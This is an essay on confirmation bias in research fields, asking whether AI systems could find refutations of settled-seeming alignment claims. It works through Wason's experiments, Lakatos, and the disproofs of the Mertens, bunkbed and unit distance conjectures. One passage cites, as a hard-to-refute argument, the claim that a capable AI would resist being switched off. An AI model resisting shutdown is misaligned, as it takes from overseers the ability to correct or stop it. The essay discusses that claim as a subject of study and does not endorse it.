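# Could AI Systems Expose Confirmation Bias in Alignment Research?

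## Confirmation bias in a research community

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice or weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Psychologists have mostly studied it in individuals solving small puzzles. The problem is harder in research communities, because a field can neglect the evidence against a shared belief even when nobody in it reasons badly. Alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, may be such a field. It is young, it relies on unproven claims, and experiments test many of those claims only indirectly.

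A run of mathematical results in 2026 made the question practical. An internal model at OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a statement in plane geometry that most experts had believed for decades without a proof. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Thomas Bloom judged that most of the human effort had probably gone into trying to prove it. If AI systems can overturn such beliefs in mathematics, perhaps they can do so in alignment too. Whether they can depends partly on what kind of mistake the experts made, if they made one.

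### Three numbers and a rule

The classic laboratory demonstration of confirmation bias is Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule. They had to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, and after each set Wason told them whether it conformed. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Six students announced the correct rule on their first try, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule.

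One 19-year-old tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5. All four fit the rule, and she announced that each number is two more than the last. Told that this was wrong, she tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99, which also fit, and announced that the middle number is the average of the other two. She reached the right rule at her fifth announcement, after 17 minutes.

Her tests could not show that her guess, "goes up by two", was too narrow, because every triple that fits it also fits the real rule, "goes up". Testing 6, 4, 2 would not have helped either, because her guess correctly predicts that it gets a no. She could only have discovered the mistake with a triple that broke her guess and still got a yes, such as 2, 4, 7. The students who were right the first time had tried eight triples on average, compared with fewer than four for those who were wrong, and far more of their triples conflicted with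 the reasons they had written down.

Klayman and Ha (1987) showed in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that people shouldn't always test the cases they expect to fail. They call the habit of Wason's students a positive test strategy, which means examining cases where you expect a yes. Wason designed his task so that the obvious guesses fell entirely inside the true rule, so positive tests always got a yes and couldn't reveal the error. If the true rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the guess "goes up by two" would have been too broad. The positive test 1, 3, 5 would have gotten a no and disproved it, while negative tests could never have revealed the error. Positive testing is therefore often a decent habit, but it fails when a guess is too narrow, and the person testing usually doesn't know whether their guess is too narrow or too broad.

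Klayman and Ha also describe a variant by Ryan Tweney and colleagues that seems to deserve more attention than it gets. The experimenter replaced "yes" and "no" with two made-up labels, DAX for triples in increasing order and MED for all others. Participants succeeded far more often, even though they ran fewer negative tests than usual. They treated MED as a second rule to discover, so they were willing to look for examples of it when they would not look for exceptions to their own rule. If that carries over to research, people may do the work of refuting a hypothesis once it is someone's project in its own right.

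Confirmation bias doesn't require a motive. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, distinguishes it from a lawyer's deliberate effort to build a case. The selectivity is unwitting and occurs even when people have no stake in the answer, as when Wason's students guessed that the rule was "goes up by two".

### How a whole field can lean

A research community has confirmation bias when its effort, publications and attention lean towards supporting a shared belief. This can happen even if no single member reasons badly. Suppose twenty researchers each think a claim is 90 per cent likely to be true. Each sensibly picks the more promising project, which is to prove the claim or build on it, so nobody looks for a refutation.

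Publication makes confirmation bias worse. Researchers can publish a partial proof of a claim, but six months of failing to find a counterexample usually goes unpublished, so a newcomer can't tell whether the claim has survived twenty private attempts to refute it or has never been tested. Later papers cite the claim as background, and readers treat the number of citations as support, although the researchers citing it may never have tested it. Herd (2026), in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, describes a related problem of double-counting. If one researcher adopts a view partly because an expert holds it, and a third person treats their opinions as independent, that person counts the expert's evidence twice.

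The result is a settled-seeming claim, which a field treats as established though nobody has proved it or tested it severely. A search's detection power, *d*, is the probability that it finds a counterexample if one exists. If the claim is true, the search finds nothing. If the claim is false, the search finds nothing with probability 1 − *d*. A search that finds nothing therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 1/(1 − *d*). This factor is ten when *d* is 0.9, about 1.05 when *d* is 0.05, and exactly 1 if nobody looked. Decades without a counterexample therefore support the claim only as much as the searches done in that time. Nickerson describes the general error, in which people ask how well an observation fits their hypothesis and forget to ask how well it would fit if the hypothesis were false.

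### Bias, or a sensible division of effort?

A field can put more effort into proving a claim than refuting it without being biased, since it should spend less time trying to refute what is probably true. If a claim is 90 per cent likely to hold, and proof and refutation would be equally valuable and equally hard to find, an hour spent on refutation is worth one-ninth as much as an hour spent on proof. This justifies giving refutation a small share of the effort, but hardly justifies giving it none. If nineteen people are already trying to prove the claim, a twentieth will mostly repeat their work, while the first person trying to refute it can test ideas that no one has tried. An early refutation would also save more work when more research depends on the claim.

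Peters, a philosopher of science, argues that values which drive researchers towards predetermined conclusions can make a group's inquiry more reliable while making the individuals' thinking worse. The group can benefit because stubborn researchers keep defending an unfashionable idea long enough for someone to test it properly. But this presumably requires stubborn researchers on more than one side, which a field lacks when a claim seems settled.

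To distinguish confirmation bias from a sensible allocation of effort, we need to know how often claims that experts held with a given confidence turned out false when somebody searched hard for flaws. If experts were 90 per cent confident in each of a set of claims and three in ten turned out false, they were overconfident. A single famous refutation doesn't show this, because even in a perfectly calibrated field one in ten of those claims will turn out false, and those are the ones that make the news. Calculating the rate also requires the results of searches that found nothing, which people mostly don't publish.

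Overconfidence still isn't quite the same as bias, and other evidence distinguishes them more directly. One could check whether researchers search more for counterexamples when a new tool makes the search ten times faster. Researchers who had been dividing their time sensibly will search more, whereas those who never considered the possibility will carry on as before. One could also test for a double standard by sending referees two papers with identical methods and opposite results and checking whether they judge the unwelcome result more harshly. Researchers' recollections help a little, since they can separate "We tried for a year and gave up" from "it never occurred to us", although memory is not very reliable once the answer is known.

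### What a counterexample does, and what people do about it

A general claim has the form "everything that meets conditions A also has property B". A counterexample is one case that meets every condition in A but lacks B, and it refutes the claim as stated, however many other cases support it. Klayman and Ha note that when feedback contains no errors, such a claim can be conclusively falsified but not conclusively verified. When a test can give wrong results, a single apparent counterexample might come from a fault in the test. Mathematics comes closest to an error-free setting, because whoever finds a counterexample can often supply a certificate, which is data or a calculation that lets others check the counterexample without trusting the finder.

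Even there, the argument tends to continue. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics, wrote *Proofs and Refutations* as a classroom dialogue about Euler's formula, in which the corners minus the edges plus the faces of a solid with flat faces equals two. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but for a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

Some of Lakatos's characters respond to the hollow cube by tightening the definition of a polyhedron to exclude it. Others restrict the claim to a safe class, such as convex solids, but this excludes many solids for which Euler's formula is true and doesn't explain what went wrong. Lakatos prefers to go back to the proof and find the step that the counterexample breaks. The standard proof begins by removing one face and stretching the remaining surface flat, as if it were rubber, which is impossible with the hollow cube. The proof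 relied on a hidden lemma, an unstated assumption that every polyhedron can be flattened this way, so Lakatos would add that assumption to the theorem as a condition.

Narrowing a definition to exclude a counterexample is sometimes legitimate, since some counterexamples exploit careless wording and don't affect the intended claim. A useful check is whether people would have accepted the narrower definition before they saw the counterexample.

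### Which alignment claims can be refuted at all?

How much damage a counterexample can do depends on the type of claim, and alignment contains at least three.

Some claims are formal statements. In 2021, for example, Alex Turner and colleagues proved that in certain simplified decision problems, most possible goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. A single decision problem that met all the theorem's conditions but violated its conclusion would show that the theorem was wrong, and a computer could check the case.

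Other claims are empirical regularities, such as the claim that a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. One misleading explanation shows that this isn't always true, but hardly anyone thinks it is. To refute the claim that it is usually true, researchers have to measure how often it holds in a fair sample, using a method that would have detected accurate explanations if they were there.

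Conceptual arguments can be hard to refute when their terms are undefined. One well-known argument is that a sufficiently intelligent system will resist being switched off whatever its goal, since it cannot achieve the goal while off. If someone presents a capable system that lets people switch it off, a defender can reply that it is not intelligent enough, or that it has no goal in the relevant sense. This is Lakatos's first response, and it is easy here because the defender has no stated definition to revise. A critic can formalise the argument and refute the formal version, but must then persuade people that it was the version they believed.

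adamShimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, tries to bring some of the field's unstated premises into the open. The post, written at the AI safety company Conjecture, lists six assumptions that serve scientists and engineers well elsewhere and that alignment researchers ought to keep questioning. Two of them concern experiment: that one can study the phenomenon directly, and that one can safely try, fail and try again. The others are that the problem has known bounds, that a system's future behaviour resembles an average of what it might do now, that one can isolate the system from its surroundings, and that it responds to interventions in a simple, predictable way. adamShimi's worry is less that researchers will debate these and get them wrong than that they will never consider them.

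Since 2022, researchers have gained much more capable models to experiment on, which somewhat eases the lack of direct access. Conjecture's own position that all six assumptions fail by default deserves the same scrutiny as the assumptions themselves, and so does the belief that "we will not get a second try", on which a good deal of alignment work rests.

### Herd's argument, and a proposal

Herd, who worked on cognitive bias before moving to alignment, thinks confirmation bias is worse in alignment than in most fields. Bias has more influence where there is less direct evidence to correct it, and the most important questions in alignment concern systems and events with no close precedent. Herd adds that small biases compound. A person chooses a framing, selects evidence within it, evaluates that evidence and later remembers some of it, and trusted colleagues have done the same. In Herd's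 rough model, someone who selects evidence carefully but is otherwise typical ends up with 69 per cent confidence in a claim that deserves 50. The point about compounding doesn't depend on these numbers, which Herd rightly calls little better than guesses. The laboratory effects behind them come mostly from students and online volunteers, often on political topics, and nobody has measured how they combine over years of expert work.

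Readers of the post gave the best reply. They pointed out that someone who has already examined a hundred objections to a position and found them all unconvincing is right to give the next one less weight, though from the outside this looks exactly like bias. Another reader added that suspicion of oneself should be strong but limited, so that a good enough argument about the subject itself can overcome it. A third objected to lowering everyone's confidence, because people need calibration and some are already underconfident.

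This seems right, but it defends only people who have worked through the objections. If nobody has seriously attacked a claim, its supporters can't point to a hundred failed objections, and it makes sense to look for objections. The case for using AI systems is that they can search for refutations more widely and persistently than researchers usually have time to.

1. Alignment research and machine learning theory rely on some settled-seeming claims.
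2. Some of those claims are false, at least as people state them.
3. Researchers have searched for refutations less than the importance of the claims warrants, partly because they believed them.
4. Some of the false claims are precise enough, or can be made precise enough, for a counterexample to be recognisable.
5. AI systems can search for such counterexamples with useful detection power, and do not share the field's beliefs so thoroughly that they overlook the same places.
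6. Other people can check what the systems find, and the field will change course when a refutation holds up.

Only Premise 3 concerns bias. Even if it is false and researchers have divided their effort sensibly, the search may still be worth running because it now takes far fewer resources.

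## The Mertens and bunkbed conjectures: refutations before large language models

Premise 5 depends on detection power, which can be very low even when a search looks exhaustive. Two conjectures that mathematicians refuted without language models show this. For the Mertens conjecture, a computer found that a false bound held in all ten quadrillion cases it checked. For the bunkbed conjecture, three mathematicians trained a neural network to produce a counterexample, found none, and later worked out that their search had no realistic chance of success.

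### Ten quadrillion confirming cases

The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides the whole number n. Otherwise, μ(n) is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, μ(6) = 1 because 6 is 2 × 3, μ(7) = −1 because 7 is prime, and μ(8) = 0 because 4 divides 8. M(n) is the sum of these values from μ(1) to μ(n).

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
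|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ(n) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| M(n) | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| √n | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 2.24 | 2.45 | 2.65 | 2.83 | 3.00 | 3.16 |

The Mertens conjecture is that |M(n)| ≤ √n for every n. Thomas Stieltjes proposed it in a letter in 1885, and Franz Mertens published it in 1897. According to *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021), Mertens relied on numerical evidence. The bound was attractive because it would have implied the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where the zeta function, central to the study of primes, equals zero. An AI-assisted proof established the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but this doesn't make the Mertens conjecture true, because the hypothesis is equivalent to a weaker statement, that |M(n)| grows no faster than n raised to any power greater than one half.

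Numerical evidence for the Mertens conjecture kept growing even after it was shown to be false in 1985. In *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture*, Hurst (2016) used seven and a half months of computing time to calculate M(n) for every n up to 10¹⁶. Apart from some very small n, the ratio of |M(n)| to √n peaked at 0.571, at n = 7,766,842,813, and went no higher even when n was a million times larger.

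There was a theoretical reason to doubt the Mertens conjecture. If you replace the nonzero values of μ with coin tosses worth 1 or −1, the running total M(n) becomes a random walk, whose absolute value eventually exceeds √n with probability 1. *Randomness of Mobius coefficents and brownian motion* (2021) concludes that the disproof was hardly surprising. That conclusion seems a little too quick, because a random walk with as many zeros as μ would be outside the bound about a fifth of the time, whereas M(n) stays inside it for at least the first ten quadrillion steps. A defender of the conjecture could fairly have replied that M(n) plainly doesn't behave like a random walk.

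Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture without finding an n that violates it. Kim and Nguyen (2025), in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, explain the method. Classical number theory expresses the ratio M(x)/√x as a sum of waves, approximately

2 Σ α cos(γ log x − ψ),

with one wave for each zero of the zeta function above the real axis. The zero determines the wave's size α, its frequency γ and its starting point ψ. The sizes add up to infinity if you include enough waves, so the ratio should exceed 1 wherever enough large waves peak together. The problem is then to choose log x so that many waves come close to their peaks at once.

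Trying values one at a time would be hopeless, so Odlyzko and te Riele used an algorithm that Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász had published in 1982. It finds short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. They built a lattice in which a short vector gives a value of log x that nearly lines up the waves. Albert Ingham had proved that if a smoothed sum of finitely many waves exceeds 1 at even one point, the true ratio must exceed 1 infinitely often. Their sum reached 1.06 at one point and −1.009 at another. Anyone can check the disproof by recomputing these sums, even though it contains no counterexample.

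It also explains why the direct checks were weak. The waves depend on log n, which rises only from 0 to about 37 as n goes from 1 to 10¹⁶. Kim and Nguyen's best result puts the first failure below exp(1.96 × 10¹⁹), a number with more than eight billion billion digits. If the failure is anywhere near that bound, the first 10¹⁶ cases cover almost none of the range that matters, and checking them has almost no detection power.

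Nobody knows where the first failure is. Tadej Kotnik and Jan van de Lune had extrapolated from computed values of M(n) and estimated that it was near exp(5.15 × 10²³). The exponent in Kim and Nguyen's bound is about 26,000 times smaller, so extrapolating from small cases seems to have misled people a second time. Their calculation took half a day on one processor core, using lattice methods that cryptographers had developed. *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025) called it futile, for now, to try to locate the first failure precisely, partly because confirming the conjecture up to exp(10¹⁹) would reveal an enormous amount about the zeros of the zeta function. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since supplied that information, but computing M(n) for that many n is still infeasible.

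### A conjecture that seemed obvious

Checking small cases can also fail when the objects are simple drawings. Pieter Kasteleyn, a Dutch physicist, proposed the bunkbed conjecture in the mid-1980s. It starts with a graph, which is a set of points with edges joining some of them. An identical copy sits above the graph, and vertical posts connect some of the points to their twins overhead. For each edge on both levels, a toss of the same coin decides whether the edge is kept or deleted, while all the posts stay. The conjecture is that, for any two points u and v on the lower level, u is at least as likely to remain connected to v as to v′, the twin above v. It covers every graph, every choice of posts and every bias of the coin.

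One example is a triangle with corners u, v and w, a single post at w, and a fair coin deciding whether each edge on either level survives. On the lower level, u connects to v if their shared edge survives (probability 1/2), or if that edge is lost but the detour through w survives (probability 1/8), for a total of 5/8. To reach v′, a path has to get from u to w below, climb the post, and get from w′ to v′ above. Each of these two crossings has probability 5/8, so the probability of reaching v′ is 25/64, compared with 40/64 for reaching v.

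It is hard to see how crossing between levels could ever be easier. "Anything our brain tells us suggests the conjecture should be true," the graph theorist Maria Chudnovsky told Quanta Magazine in *Math's 'Bunkbed Conjecture' Has Been Debunked* (2024). Mathematicians had proved the conjecture for several families of graphs, including those in which every pair of points shares an edge, and for every graph with only one or two posts. Olle Häggström had proved analogous inequalities for random walks and for a standard model of magnetism. The conjecture was also useful because it would have implied that in a regular grid with randomly deleted edges, points further apart are less likely to be connected, which physicists believe but nobody has proved.

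Igor Pak, a mathematician at UCLA, thought the bunkbed conjecture was too broad to be true because it made a claim about every graph. He began trying to disprove it in 2022. After a year without success, he turned to computers with two graduate students, Nikita Gladkov and Aleksandr Zimin.

### The search that failed and the construction that worked

In *The bunkbed conjecture is false*, Gladkov, Pak and Zimin (2025) describe the failed search as well as the disproof. They first checked every connected graph with up to eight points, and graphs with up to 15 edges from a public database. A somewhat stronger version of the conjecture held for all of them. The number of graphs grows too fast to check much further this way, so they needed a way to focus on promising ones.

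They adapted a method that Adam Zsolt Wagner published in 2021. A neural network generates graphs at random, a formula scores how close each one comes to violating a conjecture, and training adjusts the network so that later graphs score better. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward. It needs no known counterexamples and no understanding of why the conjecture might be true. Wagner used this method to disprove five open conjectures in graph theory, years before anyone ran comparable searches with the language models of 2026.

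Gladkov and colleagues had high hopes for this approach. They searched graphs of 20 and 30 points with three to five posts, on a university cluster with more than 26,000 processor cores. For each graph, they simulated 4,000 rounds of coin tosses and counted how often u reached v and how often it reached v′. Over 2,000 rounds of training, the network settled on sparse graphs with about 100 edges, and the two probabilities became almost equal, but staying on the lower level was always slightly more likely. They stopped after six runs gave nearly the same results.

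Lawrence Hollom at Cambridge opened the way in June 2024 by refuting a version of the conjecture for hypergraphs, in which one edge can join three points at once. Hollom's example has ten points, six triple edges and three posts. In the variant Hollom used, each triple edge survives on exactly one of the two levels, and a coin toss decides which. This gives 64 equally likely outcomes, few enough to check by hand. The starting point connects to the upper target in 13 of them and to the lower target in 12.

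Turning the example into an ordinary graph was harder, because Gladkov and Zimin had already proved that no arrangement of ordinary edges behaves exactly like a triple edge. An approximation was enough, so they replaced each triple edge with a chain of 1,204 points, all connected to one additional point, which has a post. This replacement sometimes fails by linking the two ends of the chain without the point that has the post. Because the chain is so long, this failure is at least 400 times rarer than the behaviour that reproduces Hollom's example, so it can't cancel the effect.

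The finished graph has 7,222 points and 14,442 edges on each level. Crossing to the upper level is more likely than staying below, but by less than 10⁻⁴³³¹. The difference is so small because almost all outcomes cancel exactly in pairs, leaving only those in which all six chains are in a rare state at once.

This is also why the neural search failed. Gladkov and colleagues later calculated that a chain of 14 points would be enough, which gives a graph with 82 points, but the difference is still only about 10⁻⁴⁷. Detecting it by simulation would take at least 10⁴⁷ samples, and they had used 4,000 per graph. With 4,000 samples the random error is nearly one percentage point, so once the two probabilities were closer than that, the score was mostly noise. A larger computing cluster would hardly have helped. They write that they should have let some edges be far more likely to survive than others,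 which allows a counterexample with 28 points, though its margin is even smaller.

So the search had almost no power to detect the counterexamples now known, and its failure was almost no evidence for the conjecture. It could easily have been mistaken for strong evidence, because thousands of rounds of training had pushed graphs towards violating the inequality and none did.

Checking also mattered. The preprint by Gladkov, Pak and Zimin (2024) sketched a counterexample with 7,523 points to a variant of the conjecture in which chance also decides where the posts go, but omitted the details. The published version gives a fuller argument and uses a graph with more than 340,000 points.

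### Evidence that no journal would print

The three had another reason for stopping. If the network had produced a graph with 100 edges in which crossing looked easier, they could not have checked all of the roughly 10³⁰ ways to delete edges from it. They could only have simulated more coin tosses, which might have made them more than 99.99 per cent confident but would never have given them a proof. In a blog post quoted by IFLScience, Pak wrote that most journals would refuse even to consider a "five sigma counterexample", a phrase that borrows the physicists' standard for announcing a discovery. Gladkov and Zimin would soon be looking for jobs, and Pak said this was really why they stopped.

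Their decision was reasonable, but it shows how a field's standard of proof can affect which searches people attempt. If only certainty counts, a search that can establish at most an overwhelming probability does little for a researcher's career, even if the result should greatly change what experts believe. Pak has suggested separate journals for such results. Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers who lists a computer as co-author, told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians will come to accept probabilistic proofs within about 50 years. Noga Alon worried that such proofs might provide less understanding of what is going on.

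A strong numerical counterexample would be valuable even without new journals, since it would give people a specific graph to study and a reason to stop trying to prove the conjecture. But it has to be reproducible, and those who report it should say how many graphs they tried, because a search through millions of graphs will turn up some that seem to violate the inequality by chance.

### "What if they are all wrong?"

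Pak made the general case for refutation in *What if they are all wrong?* (2020), before starting on the bunkbed problem. He argues that mathematicians' reasons for believing conjectures are partly circular. They call a conjecture interesting because it would imply many other statements, but some of those are already known and the rest are conjectures themselves. They then believe the conjecture because it holds in special cases and implies other conjectures, which they believe because those also hold in special cases. Pak thinks a long list of striking consequences should often make mathematicians doubt a conjecture, since it suggests that the conjecture claims too much. He also argues that disproving something everyone believes would be at least as interesting as proving it, and that mathematicians should want to know if they are working towards a false result.

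Pak puts part of the blame on how mathematicians like to see their work. Devoting your life to a famous conjecture sounds nobler than writing papers to win promotion and the respect of your peers. And since a conjecture seems less interesting once people suspect it is false, those who work on it have a reason to want it to be true. In the magazine piece *Igor Pak : "Beaucoup de conjectures mathématiques sont fausses"* ("Many mathematical conjectures are false"), Laurens (2025) reports that Pak has again appealed to colleagues to make more effort.

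This section's examples give mixed support to the suspicion of far-reaching conjectures. The Mertens conjecture implied the Riemann hypothesis and much else, and it was false. The Riemann hypothesis also had many consequences, and it was true, so the number of consequences doesn't distinguish the two. The more specific reason to doubt Mertens was that the waves could in principle add up to more than the bound allowed.

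Pak's success with the bunkbed conjecture is also weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks. Gladkov describes Pak as "a big disbeliever in old conjectures", and someone who doubts all of them will be right about the false ones. Acting on those doubts also takes time, and a year of failed attempts on one problem is a much greater risk for a student than for a tenured professor.

Proof and refutation also don't compete for effort as directly as the essay implies. The bunkbed disproof relied on inequalities and translation techniques that came from trying to understand random graphs in general. Gladkov and colleagues say the disproof makes earlier theorems about special families of graphs more valuable, because people can no longer expect a general proof to replace them.

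According to Gladkov and colleagues, various researchers had repeatedly tested versions of the bunkbed conjecture before it was refuted, but most of the failed attempts went unreported.

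## The unit distance conjecture: a refutation few had looked for

Igor Pak and his students had looked for a counterexample to the bunkbed conjecture. The unit distance conjecture was far more famous, yet hardly anyone seems to have seriously tried to refute it before an OpenAI model did so in May 2026. Nine mathematicians then wrote about the result, and several explained why they thought people had missed it. Their remarks are useful evidence about confirmation bias, though weaker than they first appear.

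### Erdős's question and his grid

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points spaced one unit apart along a line give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. In general a line gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid about 2n.

Erdős noticed that a grid gives many more pairs at distance one if you count pairs at a longer distance and then shrink the grid until that distance is one. In a large grid with spacing 1, a point away from the edge has 4 neighbours at distance 1, but 8 at distance √5 (the knight's moves in chess), 16 at √65 and 24 at √325. The number of neighbours at distance √m depends on how many ways m can be written as a sum of two squares, and 65 is both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49. By choosing m well, Erdős got about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero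 as n grows, but extremely slowly.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The maximum would then be n^(1+o(1)), meaning that for any fixed δ > 0, every large enough set of n points would have fewer than n^(1+δ) unit distances. Mathematicians could prove only much weaker upper bounds. Erdős showed that the count is at most a constant times n^(3/2), and in 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the exponent to 4/3, which is still the best known.

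OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that the conjecture was false. For some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. OpenAI was testing a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and the model produced the proof in a single attempt.

### More dimensions instead of more primes

*A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), on Terence Tao's blog What's new, gives perhaps the clearest account of why the construction works. It begins with Erdős's grid, whose points are the Gaussian integers, the complex numbers a + bi in which a and b are whole numbers. Some ordinary primes can be factorised further in the Gaussian integers, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a point at distance √65 from the origin. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) is 4 +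 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) is 8 − i, and their squared distances from the origin are 16 + 49 and 64 + 1. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of choices, so t primes give 2^t choices.

Every extra prime also makes the distance longer, and the grid has to be big enough to contain it. If the t primes are all roughly of size T, their product is about T^t, and the grid needs about that many points. Each point then has about n^(log 2/log T) partners. This would refute the conjecture if T stayed bounded as n grew, but there are only finitely many primes below any bound. Erdős therefore had to use larger primes as n grew, so T increased and the exponent tended to zero.

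The OpenAI construction makes n grow by raising the degree of a number field while keeping the primes the same. A number field is a system of numbers that you get by adding the roots of some equation to the fractions, and its degree is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its members. For example, the numbers a + bi + c√3 + di√3, where a, b, c and d are fractions, form a field of degree 4. In a field of degree D, a suitable prime splits into D factors, which form D/2 pairs, so t primes give 2^(Dt/2) choices. The grid now has D dimensions and needs about T^(Dt/2) points. The exponent is still log 2/log T, but T no longer has to increase as n grows, so the exponent doesn't shrink. Each grid point is still a complex number, and therefore a point in the plane.

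In most number fields, however, a number can factorise in more than one way, and some of the choices do not correspond to actual members of the field. The proof sorts the choices into classes and uses the largest class, which is big enough as long as the number of classes grows more slowly than the number of choices. In the 1960s Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had found infinite towers of number fields, each field containing the one before, that limit how fast the number of classes grows. Later number theorists had shown how to make chosen primes split all the way up such a tower.

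In the companion paper to the announcement, Alon and colleagues simplified the proof and got the first explicit gain, an exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin, one of those colleagues, sharpened every step and reached 1.014 in *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem* (2026). Within days the mathematician Naslund, working partly with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, had raised it to 1.0358, according to the public tracker *Erdős unit distance exponent*. Sawin also showed that this kind of argument cannot get past about 1.243, so the true exponent is still unknown.

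These exponents only matter for enormous sets. If you take the formulas at face value, Sawin's sets overtake Erdős's grid once n has roughly 10²¹ digits, and even with an exponent of 1.0358, n would need about 100 million digits. As with the Mertens conjecture, checking small cases had almost no chance of revealing a counterexample, so someone had to find this one by theory.

### What the mathematicians remembered

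In the companion paper, W. T. Gowers writes that he had thought about the problem a little, but "it never occurred to me to try to disprove it". A result on a related problem had convinced him that the conjecture was true. If no distance occurs more than n^(1+o(1)) times among n points, then the roughly n²/2 pairs of points must have at least n^(1−o(1)) different distances. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had proved that they do, and Gowers assumed that somebody would eventually prove the unit distance conjecture too.

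Guth and Katz's theorem supported the unit distance conjecture, but not by much. Proving a consequence of a conjecture makes the conjecture more likely, but by less than people tend to imagine. Someone who was 70 per cent confident in the conjecture and 90 per cent confident in its consequence should become about 78 per cent confident in the conjecture (0.7/0.9) once the consequence is proved. Pak had complained about this circular sort of comfort.

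Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, thinks that Erdős's own steady belief in the conjecture helped to direct effort towards proving it, and that Erdős was in turn encouraged as decades passed without a better construction. To find the counterexample, in Bloom's view, a good mathematician had to do four things:

- spend significant time on the problem;
- try seriously to disprove it, despite what Erdős believed;
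- expect enough from other number fields to explore them at length;
- know enough class field theory, the subject that supplies the towers, to see that existing results would finish the job.

Only one of these is about believing the conjecture. Daniel Litt, an algebraic geometer, also suggests more than one reason why a well-known problem sometimes turns out to have a fairly short, clever solution. People may have anchored on a wrong belief or approach, or the solution may need ideas from a field they don't know. Both possibilities make Litt uncomfortable, because they suggest that the incentives to specialise have kept mathematicians from doing some good work.

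Melanie Matchett Wood believes that people with the companion paper's range of expertise would have found a counterexample if they had come together a month earlier to look for one, and had worked for about as long as they later spent studying the model's solution. But without the model's proof, they had no particular reason to do so.

Arul Shankar read the model's chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer, and found that a significant majority of it went into constructing a counterexample. Shankar puts this down to some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a predisposition to attempt constructions. These explanations have very different implications for using such models to test claims that seem settled. A model with good intuition would mostly try to refute false conjectures, while one merely predisposed to constructions would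 try to refute true ones just as often and waste a lot of computation. This conjecture happened to be false, so you would have to read the model's working on some true ones as well to tell which explanation is right.

### Why people who looked might have stopped

The Mathematical Association of America column *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem* says the crucial factor was working on the hypothesis that Erdős was wrong, together with a willingness to put in the effort. That willingness deserves more weight than it usually gets, because anyone who doubted the conjecture would have found their first efforts discouraging.

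Will Sawin explains why. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix some other number field and use more and more primes. But as the formula log 2/log T suggests, a higher degree doesn't help if T still has to grow, and Sawin's more careful calculation gives exactly Erdős's bound for any fixed field. So a mathematician could have doubted the conjecture, thought to use number fields, done the calculation correctly, and seen no sign that the choice of field mattered. They would have had no obvious reason to try a sequence of fields next.

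At Boris Alexeev's suggestion, Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample from a varying family of number fields, but kept their degree bounded. Tsimerman thought of letting the degree grow, but it seemed "a very scary dynamic", because you have to decide how large the primes are, how much they split and how big a region to use, with little intuition to guide you, and such attempts often fail. Belief in the conjecture can't explain this failure, since Tsimerman was trying to refute it and knew the relevant number theory. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* says that anyone else who looked was also unlikely to follow such a tedious path without some hint of success. Tsimerman suspects that AI systems have an advantage here because they can keep going for longer without getting overwhelmed.

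Erdős hadn't discouraged disproofs with his prizes either. Bloom traces two offers for a proof or disproof, one of $300 to 1982 and one of $500 to 1995. However, a copy of his catalogue entry at Prime Reboot also lists a 1980s offer of $250 for the upper bound alone. I doubt that a few hundred dollars decided what anybody worked on.

Reputation probably mattered more, and it could have motivated attempts at either a proof or a disproof. Gowers would have recommended the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation if a person had written it. But mathematicians expected a proof to teach them more. Bloom says that some in the area may be disappointed, since the counterexample brings none of the powerful new geometric tools that a proof would probably have required. If a proof was worth more, the imbalance of effort isn't by itself a sign of bias.

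The catalogue entry is a different kind of evidence because it predates the refutation. It mentions that Pavel Valtr had found another way of measuring distance in the plane for which some sets of n points have about n^(4/3) unit distances. The What's new post gives a simpler example, which replaces the unit circle with a parabola and reaches the same n^(4/3) with a suitable rectangular grid. The entry correctly presents Valtr's result as part of the reason the conjecture is hard to prove, since any proof must use some special feature of ordinary distance. But the result was also a reason to wonder whether the conjecture was true.

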